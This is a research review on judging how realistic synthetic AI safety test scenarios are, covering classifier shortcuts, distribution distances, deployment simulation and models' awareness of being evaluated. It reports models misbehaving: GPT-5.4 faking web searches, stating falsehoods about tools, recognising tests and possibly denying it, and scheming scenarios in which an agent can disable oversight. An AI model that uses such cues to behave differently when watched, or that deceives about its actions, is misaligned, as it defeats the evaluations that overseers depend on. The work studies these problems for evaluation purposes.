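A classifier takes a shortcut when it separates two sets by a feature unrelated to the question. Suh and Chang (2026) show how much this can matter in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*. They trained classifiers to tell apart seven collections of conversations between people and language models, so every user was human. In three pairs of closely related collections, the classifiers identified the source from the user's messages alone, with accuracy ranging from 62.8 percent for two releases of WildChat to 86.8 percent.

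A detector could therefore reach 87 percent accuracy even when every conversation is real. Anyone who reports how well a classifier separates synthetic cases from WildChat should also report how well the same method separates WildChat from another real collection, because the first figure is hard to interpret without that baseline.

Suh and Chang then changed what the classifier could read, using WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat, a collection of conversations users had made public. Guessing at random among the three sources would be right 33.3 percent of the time.

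| What the classifier could read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| User messages, without redaction marks (baseline) | 72.5% |
| Baseline plus the model's replies | 94.2% |
| Baseline plus redaction marks and similar tags | 78.7% |
| Baseline in lower case | 71.9% |
| First user message only | 68.8% |
| Number of turns and user's word count only | 38.8% |

The model's replies were by far the largest shortcut, probably because they reveal which model wrote them and roughly when. Suh and Chang masked every reply by replacing it with the same placeholder. Masking removes more useful information from agent transcripts, where the replies contain the tool calls and therefore much of the evidence about the environment. Alternatively, one model could write new replies for both sets, much as Williams and colleagues did for the final replies in WildChat.

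Researchers can also mask dates and redaction marks. About half of the ShareChat conversations contained tags such as a placeholder for a web address. Any redaction marks in SWE-chat need masking too.

Researchers can match for length and subject by selecting real and synthetic cases with the same mix of each. Suh and Chang matched pairs of collections on what users wanted, the topic, how later turns related to earlier ones, and the number of turns and words. Classifier accuracy fell by only 3.0 to 6.0 points and stayed between 74.9 and 83.2 percent, so these categories did not capture most of the difference. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) gives each simulated user the task of a real one, so the tasks match from the start. For the disk-space case, the team could start from real sessions in which a developer ran out of space.

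A classifier can also go wrong when sessions from the same repository appear in both the training and test data. One repository dominates SWE-chat, so a classifier trained on it could learn that project's file names and label anything containing them as real. The remedy is to put all sessions from a repository in either the training data or the test data. Synthetic transcripts that come from the same seed instruction should also stay together.

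Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much ordinary train-test splits can inflate a classifier's score. The study combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 prompts in all, and trained probes to detect the malicious ones. For one model, the AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where prompts from every dataset appear in both training and test data, but it fell to 0.912 when each whole dataset was held out in turn. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6 percent accuracy. This helps explain the fall, because 11 of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so identifying one of them also revealed the prompt's label. Fomin also tried several standard corrections, including reweighting the samples and training against this shortcut, but none closed the gap.

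Removing features one at a time, as in the table, shows how much each contributes. For example, removing capital letters lowered the classifier's score by only 0.6 points. But this method can understate the importance of a cue that appears in two places. If both the greeting and the sign-off reveal a simulated user, removing only one may change almost nothing, so researchers should also remove likely cues together.

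### The format of a test

Researchers who study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, often train probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as multiple choice, so the probe may detect the layout and not the test. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with four sets of prompts:

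- benchmark questions in their usual layout
- opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared
- ShareGPT messages that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions
- opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue, as examples of test material that looks casual

Benchmark questions were typically about twice as long as the ShareGPT messages, so Devbunova sampled the messages to match them in length. This left 1,076 prompts in each of the first two sets. The probe used activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model.

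Devbunova first trained the probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT messages. It labelled 98.8 percent of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the ordinary messages. But it also labelled 94.5 percent of the rewritten ShareGPT messages as tests, and none of the MuTual lines. Putting the ShareGPT messages into formal academic prose without changing the layout had almost no effect on its labels.

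The rewriting had added ready-made answers to some messages, which gave the probe a new shortcut. Until Devbunova removed these answers, the probe labelled only 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice versions as tests, which shows that a stray cue can hide an effect as well as create one.

Devbunova then trained a probe on all four sets, so that layout no longer predicted the right answer. Errors on the rewritten messages fell to 7.2 percent, and the probe labelled every MuTual line as a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes this as recovering a genuine signal of context. But the training and test prompts came from the same sources, so the probe could have learned to recognise MuTual, much as Suh and Chang's classifiers recognised WildChat. It also labelled none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests, which would be odd if it had learned what a test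 is. Devbunova used only linear probes and one model, so larger models may represent the difference in other ways.

A probe trained on differences in layout is unlikely to respond to tone, but a model asked whether it is being evaluated can use any cue it detects, including tone. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) placed short paragraphs alongside programming questions and asked models whether they were being evaluated. Paragraphs written in the style of an AI researcher, with technical terms and citations, raised the rate of "evaluation" verdicts by 13 to 27 percent compared with ordinary writing.

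### Missing tests on harmful agent transcripts

None of these studies trained a detector on harmful agent transcripts, and none distinguished generated attacks or jailbreaks from real ones. Fomin's probes come closest, but they separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, whether a person or a model wrote them.

Work on agents has so far used harmless tasks. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) measures distances between synthetic agent transcripts and reference data instead of training a detector, and its "real" data come from three existing benchmarks. *Simulated Control Evals* (2026) tested how easily simulated agent sessions could be told apart from sessions recorded at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, but treated all of those sessions as honest work.

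A detector trained on harmful synthetic cases and ordinary real ones would mostly learn to recognise harm, so a fair test needs real harmful cases. Suppose a team took the 95 or so severe cases of weakened monitoring or review that the Transluce team's judges found in SWE-chat, matched them with 95 synthetic cases and held out half of all the cases for testing. If the classifier's true accuracy was 60 percent, the test would distinguish it from chance only about six times in ten. Splitting the data by repository could leave even fewer usable cases.

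### How to read a high or low score

When accuracy is high, researchers should find the cue the classifier relies on and check whether the target could see it during the run. Redaction marks that a curator added afterwards could not have affected the target's behaviour, and neither could the older model's replies in the reference set. Researchers should mask these harmless cues and retrain the classifier. The target does see a tool called `free_disk_space` before it acts, but the name might not change what it does. Researchers can check by giving the tool an ordinary name and running the scenario again to see whether the target behaves differently.

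A low score may mean only that the classifier was weak. In Suh and Chang's three-way test, accuracy was 65.3 percent with 400 training conversations per collection and 72.5 percent with 40,000. Using the largest language model instead of the smallest to read the text raised accuracy from 69.7 to 73.8 percent. One safeguard is to plant a known flaw, such as the word "genuine" in a tenth of the synthetic messages, and check that the classifier finds it.

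The choice of reference set can also produce a low score. Suh and Chang trained simulated users on different collections of real chats and found that each simulator reproduced patterns from the collection it was trained on. A classifier trained only on real conversations correctly identified which of two collections a simulator was trained on in 59.3 to 75.1 percent of cases. A simulator trained on WildChat may therefore look more realistic when compared with WildChat than with recent deployment logs.

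The target may also detect signs of a synthetic case that the classifier cannot. A linear classifier on embeddings could score 50 percent on the disk-space cases even if the directory sizes total more than the disk can hold, which a capable target could detect by adding them up.

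## Distance between a synthetic set and deployment logs

A set of scenarios can misrepresent deployment even if no detector could tell any single case from a real one. Suppose a company's logs contain many sessions in which an agent could have done harm. The danger was accidental deletion in 60 percent of them, over-broad permissions (wider access than the task needed) in 30 percent, and credential misuse (using a password or key without authorisation) in 10 percent. A team then generates a synthetic set in which every transcript would pass for real, but the generator writes too many cases of credential misuse because they make better stories than accidental deletions.

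| Risk | Deployment logs | Synthetic set | Logs ÷ synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental deletion | 60% | 20% | 3.0 |
| Over-broad permissions | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Credential misuse | 10% | 60% | 0.17 |

Suppose also that the target mishandles 10 percent of the deletion cases, 5 percent of the permission cases and 1 percent of the credential cases. It would fail in 7.6 percent of the risky sessions in deployment but only 3.6 percent of the synthetic ones. The team would understate the deployment failure rate by more than half, even though every case was realistic and every verdict was correct.

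### Distance over risk categories

The simplest distances compare the shares in the table. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) applies this formula to real and synthetic records. Here it is ½ × (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5), or 0.5, so the team would have to move half of the synthetic cases to other categories to match the logs. Total variation also limits a classifier's accuracy, though here it is calculated from the category labels alone. If the target fails equally often within each category in both sets, its overall failure rates can differ by at most 50 percentage points.

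The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of each ratio in the last column and averages the results, weighted by the shares in the logs:

KL(logs ‖ synthetic) = 0.6 ln 3 + 0.3 ln 1.5 + 0.1 ln (1/6) ≈ 0.60 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Swapping the two sets gives 0.77 nats, so researchers have to state the direction. The divergence from the logs to the synthetic set is large when the synthetic set lacks things that are common in the logs, and the reverse divergence is large when the synthetic set is full of things that are rare in the logs. If the synthetic set had no permission cases, the 0.60 would become infinite. Researchers can avoid this by adding a small amount to every category or by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set with the average of the two. It is 0.16 nats in this example and cannot exceed 0.69.

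These figures all depend on the taxonomy. If the team merges deletion and credential misuse into "harm to data or accounts", that category makes up 70% of the logs and 80% of the synthetic set, and total variation falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If the team instead splits deletion into scratch files and backups, and the logs contain only scratch-file deletions while the synthetic set contains only backup deletions, total variation rises to 0.7. Merging categories can never increase the distance, so a low figure over a few broad categories is weak evidence of a match.

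Finer categories need more data, however. Two random samples of 100 sessions each from the same logs would differ by chance by about 0.07 on average over the three categories in the table. Over 50 equally common categories, they would differ by nearly 0.4.

Safety benchmarks often give each category equal weight, but real misuse is spread unevenly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, assembled 200 harmful prompts in 14 hazard categories. A balanced core of 140 prompts has ten per category, mostly from an existing benchmark. The other 60 come from LMSYS-Chat-1M and preserve patterns in real harmful queries. Subtracting the core from the category totals shows that 44 of those 60 concern hate, sexual content or child sexual exploitation, while seven categories, including indiscriminate weapons and intellectual property, have none. The total variation distance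 between the category distributions of the core and the 60 real prompts is about 0.56, and chance would explain a little under 0.2 of that. The true gap is probably wider, because the study capped the number of real prompts from any one category.

### Distances on the text

Category shares depend only on labels, so they can match even if the deletion cases in the logs mostly involve build folders and the synthetic ones all involve a company's last backup. Researchers therefore also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about.

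Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities. It needs a kernel, which is a function that scores the similarity of two embeddings, usually from near 0 for very different texts to 1 for identical ones:

MMD² = average similarity within the real set + average similarity within the synthetic set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the average similarity is 0.30 within the real set, 0.50 within the synthetic set and 0.25 between them, MMD² is 0.30. If both sets came from the same source, texts from different sets would be as similar on average as texts from the same set, and MMD² would be close to zero. MMD² has no natural scale, so researchers shuffle the real and synthetic labels many times and check whether the true labels give a larger value than almost all of the shuffled ones. The value also depends on the kernel's width. A very wide kernel detects little more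 than a difference in the average embedding, while a very narrow one gives almost every pair of different texts a similarity near zero.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied MMD and a related distance to two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, and to 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The average similarity was 0.19 between prompts within the benchmarks and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and real queries. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020), so they do not seem to be samples of the same population of attacks.

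But a collection of attacks should differ from a sample of ordinary chat, which is mostly requests for code, essays and advice. Kaur acknowledges this and notes that the benchmarks could still be close to real attack traffic, for which no large public collection seems to exist. The reference set should therefore be the part of deployment that the scenarios are meant to represent. For the disk-space case, that would be sessions in which an agent could delete something, rather than all coding sessions.

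The Fréchet distance summarises each set of embeddings by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and which ones vary together. *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (2026), which uses it on images, gives the formula:

FD = ‖μ_real − μ_syn‖² + Tr(Σ_real) + Tr(Σ_syn) − 2 Tr[(Σ_real Σ_syn)^½]

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When each text is represented by one number, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The distance treats each set as a single bell-shaped cloud, which can hide large differences. Suppose half of real users write terse commands, which score −1 on some scale, and half write long specifications, which score +1. A generator whose messages have scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation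 1 would have a Fréchet distance of zero, even though most of its messages would fall between the two styles, where no real user writes.

*LOB-ID* (2026), a study of synthetic stock-market data, deliberately produced this failure by making market data as unlike the real data as possible while keeping the mean and covariance of the embeddings close to the real values. The Fréchet distance rose somewhat but greatly understated the change, while another distance placed the altered data far outside the range for two real samples. Small samples are also a problem, because the covariance matrix for embeddings of 1,024 numbers has 524,800 distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from 500 transcripts.

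*MAUVE* (2021) introduced a score that does not assume the embeddings form a bell-shaped cloud. The method pools real and synthetic embeddings, sorts them into clusters and finds the share of each set in each cluster, giving a table like the one for the three risks. It then blends the two sets in varying proportions and measures how far each set diverges from each blend. For the three risks, an equal blend is 40, 25 and 35 percent. The logs diverge from it by 0.17 nats and the synthetic set by 0.14. The score combines the results for all blends into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the shares are identical.

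In practice, two halves of the same real data score below 1. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data with privacy guarantees, therefore recommends first comparing two separate samples of real data, then comparing synthetic with real data at the same sample size. *GEMCo* (2026) did this with 124 real counselling conversations. Human replies from one half scored 0.818 against those from the other half. A model tuned to imitate the counsellors scored 0.742, and an off-the-shelf model with a detailed prompt scored 0.214. The tuned model was thus 0.076 below the score for real data, a much smaller gap than the 0.258 between its score and 1.

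*GEMCo* embedded each reply without the conversation around it, as did *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* in its own use of MAUVE. A reply that makes no sense in context can therefore still count as a good match. For agents, this method would not detect a command output that contradicts an earlier one.

### Fidelity and coverage as separate scores

A single distance does not show whether a generator produces cases that never occur in deployment or omits cases that do. Many researchers therefore report precision, the share of synthetic cases that lie close to some real case, and recall, the share of real cases that lie close to some synthetic one. A set containing only realistic credential misuse would have a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.1 against the logs in the example. Both scores can miss wrong proportions, because they measure whether each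 kind of case is present. The original synthetic set, with its 20, 20 and 60 percent, would score 1 on both if its cases resembled the real ones within each category.

Mehri and colleagues used a version that does respond to the mix. They sorted their descriptions of real and simulated users into 500 clusters and calculated the KL divergence in both directions, one to measure missing behaviour and the other invented behaviour. They also compared real users with other real users who had similar goals, which gave a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest simulator for coding, scored 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the coding figure to 0.226. Mixing similar simulators did not help, and many of the 24 were similar, with a divergence below 0.10 in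 30 percent of pairwise comparisons.

Privacy protection can reduce coverage of the rare cases that safety testers need. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) generates synthetic stand-ins for private text under a privacy rule that requires rare texts to have no close neighbour in the output. In its results, common texts were closer to a synthetic text than rare texts were. A company that released a synthetic version of its logs under such a rule would protect its users, but would probably leave out a one-off incident such as an agent wiping a database.

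### Dependence on the embedding

An embedding can only reveal differences in the text it covers. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) points out that several embedding models common in this research cut off text after 256 tokens (word fragments) by default, and one after 75. An agent's system prompt alone may be longer than 256 tokens. If synthetic and real sessions used the same system prompt, the distance between them could be almost zero whatever the agent did afterwards. The study also found that weaker embedding models can inflate the MAUVE score for the same synthetic data. Kaur's neural comparison uses one of these weaker models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, although truncation matters less for short prompts.

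The choice of text to embed can affect the measured distance more than the choice of embedding model. When Mehri and colleagues embedded raw conversations instead of descriptions of the user's behaviour, every simulator seemed close to real users, because the simulated users had the same goals as the real ones and their conversations shared subjects and vocabulary. Changing the embedding model or the number of clusters left the ranking of simulators largely intact, with rank correlations of at least 0.80 for the embedding model and 0.94 for the number of clusters. Researchers can therefore rely more on how generators rank than on the size of any one distance.

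It also helps to report an example of a bad score. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* scored 3,000 texts from unrelated datasets the same way it scored its synthetic texts. A score like this and one from comparing two real samples give readers both ends of the scale.

### Forecasting failures from real conversations

None of these distances shows whether a difference affects the target's behaviour. Simulated users may thank the agent too often without changing what it deletes, while one unusual tool could change every result. A more direct approach is to measure distance in outcomes by checking whether the set produces the same failures as real use, at the same rates.

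Williams and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with a method they call deployment simulation. They picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and discarded everything after each one. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about tool results, and the researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. After the release, they graded real conversations with the new model in the same way. The study covered four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations.

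One comparison tested deployment simulation against OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covered 27 changes in rates, across nine kinds of disallowed content and three successive releases. Thirteen of the rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes (92 percent), and the Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54 percent). Over all 27 changes, deployment simulation was right about 20 and the Challenging Prompts about 16. Three of the six large changes that the Challenging Prompts missed involved extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the collection predicted no change. Without those three, it was right about 7 of 10 large changes. Both methods used real users' words, so the comparison is mainly evidence for using a representative mix of prompts, not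 for using natural text.

The forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always hundreds of times as common as others. For the 20 rates published for GPT-5.4, the forecasts' correlation works out at about 0.88, while reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, gives about 0.87.

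Williams and colleagues tested their GPT-5.4 forecasts against this simple baseline, and the forecasts did not beat it overall (p = 0.66). They were better in 11 of 20 categories. When a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were better in 8 of 11. The method therefore seems most useful when behaviour shifts, which is also when a developer most needs a warning. Some of the rates, per 100,000 replies, show both sides:

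| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Facts the model knew were invented | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast of how often this would happen was too low by a factor of 21, while the old rate would have been too low by a factor of about 3. The method was better at discovering the behaviour. When the researchers went back to GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, they found that their automated audit of simulated replies would have caught it before release.

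To find the source of such errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Any remaining difference from the actual rates had to come from the test environment, for example from tools that worked differently. They then compared this run with one in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations from the GPT-5.2 period, to isolate the effect of using older conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that its sampling software differed from the software that serves ChatGPT users, and has since addressed this. Agents are harder to test because their tools depend on files and services that change, so the researchers had to use a model to simulate the tools' results.

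Differences between the test environment and the live product were probably the main reason that one forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, even though the test drew on real users, real requests and a representative mix. Fully invented scenarios have many more possible sources of error, because the auditor also invents the user and the system prompt.

Using WildChat's older conversations raised the average error only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions based on them were correct about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The graders used the models' private reasoning to detect deception, but outside researchers usually cannot read it. Without it, the average WildChat error for deception was 3.1 instead of 2.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

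Matching rates can also both be wrong. The same grader scored the forecasts and the real conversations, so any kind of deception it always misses would be left out of both rates.

### Simulated users and the results they produce

When a model plays the user throughout, the results can differ even more from real use. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) replaced simulated customers with people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests and a program checks whether it made the right changes to a database. The agent was always GPT-4o, but switching the simulated user from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 raised its success rate on the retail tasks from 67.0 to 75.9 percent.

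The comparison with people used 18 tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate over five runs with a simulated user was spread evenly across six levels from 0 to 100 percent, with three tasks at each level. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each attempted four of these tasks. With the American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time, close to the simulated average of 50 percent that the choice of tasks had fixed in advance. The average gap within a difficulty level was larger, at 15.1 points. With these participants, the agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated user, and only 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60 percent.

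Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be an artefact, because some of those tasks could have had five unlucky runs. Luck is a weaker explanation at the 60 percent level, which is close to the agent's average. The gaps also varied by group, at 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The kinds of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 percent of the simulated failures and 24.5 percent of the human ones, where the user was more often at fault. A team that worked only from simulations would spend its time on the agent's execution errors and might never learn how the agent copes with a confused customer. In a safety test, the equivalent of that customer would be a developer who misremembers which directory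 holds the backup.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 user simulators on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators, which gave more information up front and complained less.

Their results also suggest that more realistic text does not always come with more realistic outcomes. Of the 16 simulators in the main results, GPT-4o was among the worst at matching people's communication style, scoring 31.5 out of 100, but its task outcomes were the closest to people's. Qwen3-235B had the best style score, 60.8, but its outcomes matched people's somewhat less closely. In a small trial on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the findings made some features of GPT-5-mini's messages more human, but its outcome error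 rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Both studies used harmless customer-service tasks with people playing a part, so they do not establish how large the gap would be for misuse or for coding agents.

### Private logs, changing use and rare harms

The best logs are private, so outside researchers can measure the distance from a synthetic set to SWE-chat or WildChat, but they cannot know how far either of those collections is from current use of a particular product. Companies could help without releasing conversations by publishing the share of sessions in each risk category, the category definitions, and the error rate of the labeling.

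Deployment also changes while researchers are measuring it. Williams and colleagues found that a typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. They had sampled conversations from long periods and concluded that sampling the most recent ones might have been better. Even from recent logs, researchers cannot learn how people will use an ability that no earlier model had.

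Rare harms are the hardest to measure, because a sample may contain none. If a test of *n* independent cases produces no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95 percent confidence). For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, Kaur gives the exact bound as 0.57 percent, or one in 174. A model that fails on one in 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 about 59 percent of the time, and a test would need 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5 percent. A team studying coding agents would need about 5,600 random sessions for a 95 percent chance of including at least one case of hard-to-reverse damage, at the rate Tang and colleagues found.

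Synthetic variants add less information than their number suggests. If a team writes 25 variants of each of 40 seed instructions, and results for variants of the same seed have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 scenarios carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. Any bound on the failure rate also applies only to the mix of scenarios that the team tested. A model could pass every scenario involving credentials and still fail on a kind of deletion that the set barely covers.

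### When a test should depart from the deployment mix

A synthetic set that matches the logs would contain too few cases in which a mistake cannot be undone, so testers add more of them. They also add deliberate attacks, since the logs only record what past attackers tried and a new model may attract different attackers. Testers also add cases involving new tools and permissions, which have no logs yet.

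The team can still estimate the deployment rate if it knows the real share of each category. In the example, it would count each deletion case three times, each permission case one and a half times and each credential case one sixth of a time, which corrects the estimate from 3.6 percent to 7.6 percent. However, 1,000 reweighted cases give an estimate only about as precise as 440 cases from a matching set would. Reweighting also works only if the cases within each category resemble the real ones. If every synthetic deletion involves the last backup, reweighting cannot estimate the rate for deletions of build folders.

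*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar correction by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how often such requests appear in WildChat. The results are rough, but they show that a 1 percent failure rate can matter far more on a common request than on a rare one. Williams and colleagues suggest that future deployment simulations could oversample conversations likely to cause failures and then correct for the oversampling, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million.

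For some harms nobody knows the real share, so a stress test cannot yield a rate. It can still provide evidence about whether a model is safe if safe and unsafe models would respond differently. In Kaur's example, an attack campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same evidence from a fixed list of prompts could take about 4,400 prompts, if unsafe models failed on one prompt in 1,000 and safe ones on one in 2,000. But if the campaign succeeds against 90 percent of both, its result provides no evidence either way. The crude disk-space case has the opposite weakness, since a careful agent and a careless one would probably both refuse the gloating saboteur.

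## Language models that rate one transcript at a time

A language model can read a single transcript and judge whether it comes from a test, without labelled training examples or a large sample of logs. It can also follow what happens in the transcript, so it may detect contradictions that a classifier would miss. Its judgments are harder to interpret than a classifier's accuracy, because they depend on the wording of the question and on the model's prior estimate of how common tests are.

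### How researchers obtain a rating

The simplest procedure uses a judge model that took no part in the run. Kissane and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a finished transcript and asked whether the transcript's primary objective was "to help a real end-user with a genuine task" or to test the AI. The judge reasoned about the question, then returned a number from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real).

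In post-hoc questioning, the target itself judges the transcript. Souly and colleagues loaded each run back into the target's context as the target's own conversation, then added a user message asking whether the exchange so far had been an evaluation. The target gave a short explanation and a verdict. In the disk-space case, the target would get this question just after deleting `pg_old_march` or refusing to delete it.

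Researchers can also use a monitor to search the target's reasoning and replies for verbalized awareness, without interacting with the target. Kissane and colleagues adapted their monitor's prompt from one by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming. Under this prompt, the monitor should flag remarks that the situation itself is artificial, but not responses to facts within it. For example, it should flag "This looks like a test of whether I check the backups" but not "the off-site copies have expired, so I should ask first". The monitor returns true or false, with exact quotations that a person can check.

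Petri's default judge scores a transcript on all its dimensions in one call. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) labelled 65 transcripts by hand and found that a judge scoring one dimension per call agreed better with their labels. However, they chose only transcripts that at least one version of the judge had flagged, so the comparison could not reveal remarks that every version had missed.

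Rollbacks can also hide a target's awareness that it is being tested. When the target mentions a test, Petri's auditor may rewind the conversation and try again, which can leave no such remark in the final branch. Souly and colleagues therefore measured awareness in the final branch, in any branch and as an average over branches. Kissane and colleagues told the auditor to rewind whenever the target mentioned a test and to rewrite its own message more realistically. Mentions in the final branches fell, but the team gave up on the approach. Some of that drop could come from retrying until the target happened not to mention a test.

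### Recognition when asked and unasked

Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and ordinary use. They also ran two monitors on the original model's reasoning, one for explicit reasoning about being in an alignment evaluation and one for "metagaming", a broader category that covers reasoning about the oversight process. The results show that prompted and unprompted recognition of tests can differ widely.

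| Transcripts | Flagged by the detector | Explicit awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Alignment tests | 98.9–100% | 1.2–26.8% | 61.9–76.0% |
| Capability tests | 98.9–100% | None detected | 0.84% or more |

The lack of explicit mentions in the capability tests is unsurprising, since a mathematics problem gives a model little reason to think about alignment. The difference in the alignment tests is more informative, because the detector flagged almost every run but GPT-5.2 had explicitly considered being tested in at most about a quarter of them. The metagaming figures also show that the rate of unprompted awareness depends heavily on what the monitor counts.

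The tests covered question-answering and agent tasks and included private as well as public material, so familiarity with published benchmarks is unlikely to explain the detector's success. But the detector relied largely on format, so its near-perfect score is weak evidence about scenarios without an exam format, such as the routine disk-space case. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new replies to real conversations, all three measures stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their values for ordinary use.

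Ahlqvist and colleagues treat unprompted mentions as a lower bound on awareness and prompted detection as probably closer to an upper bound. Mentions tend to undercount awareness because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and because a monitor can search only the text it receives. In their study, Sonnet 4.6's reasoning was always readable, Opus 4.8's came as summaries, and some GPT-5.5 transcripts contained no reasoning. GPT-5.5 rarely mentioned being tested in ordinary Petri audits, but when it had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it mistook the audit for the real one only 1 percent of the time.

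Prompted detection tends to overestimate test recognition because the question makes the model consider a possibility it might otherwise have ignored. A fresh judge also sees the whole transcript, including turns after the target made its choice. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvalDetectBench* that a model unable to recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one on its own.

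This upper bound can fail, however. A badly chosen question may not reveal what a model can detect, and a fresh judge may be less capable than the target. A model could also recognise a test and deny it. Li and colleagues note that neither they nor earlier researchers tested whether models answer honestly.

The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Souly and colleagues compared a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5 in scenarios where the target had a chance to sabotage safety research. With reasoning on, the Opus model mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1 percent of cases, compared with 36.3 percent for Sonnet. But the Opus model was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate in some settings when asked to distinguish the tests from real use. A developer who monitored only the reasoning could wrongly conclude that the Opus model was worse at recognising tests.

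### Early measurements and attempts at disguise

Needham, Edkins and colleagues were the first to systematically measure how well models tell evaluation from deployment, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as one or the other. According to Li and colleagues, the highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts.

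In the same year, *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* described an attempt to use such ratings to make a set of tests more realistic. It started from scenarios by Apollo Research in which an agent reads an internal memo and learns that its employer's goal conflicts with its own instructions. The agent also learns that an oversight system will shut it down if it pursues the wrong goal, and that it can edit the system's settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the probability that these scenarios were evaluations at 0.90 to 0.98. For a varied set of real agent prompts, its estimates were mostly between 0.1 and 0.35.

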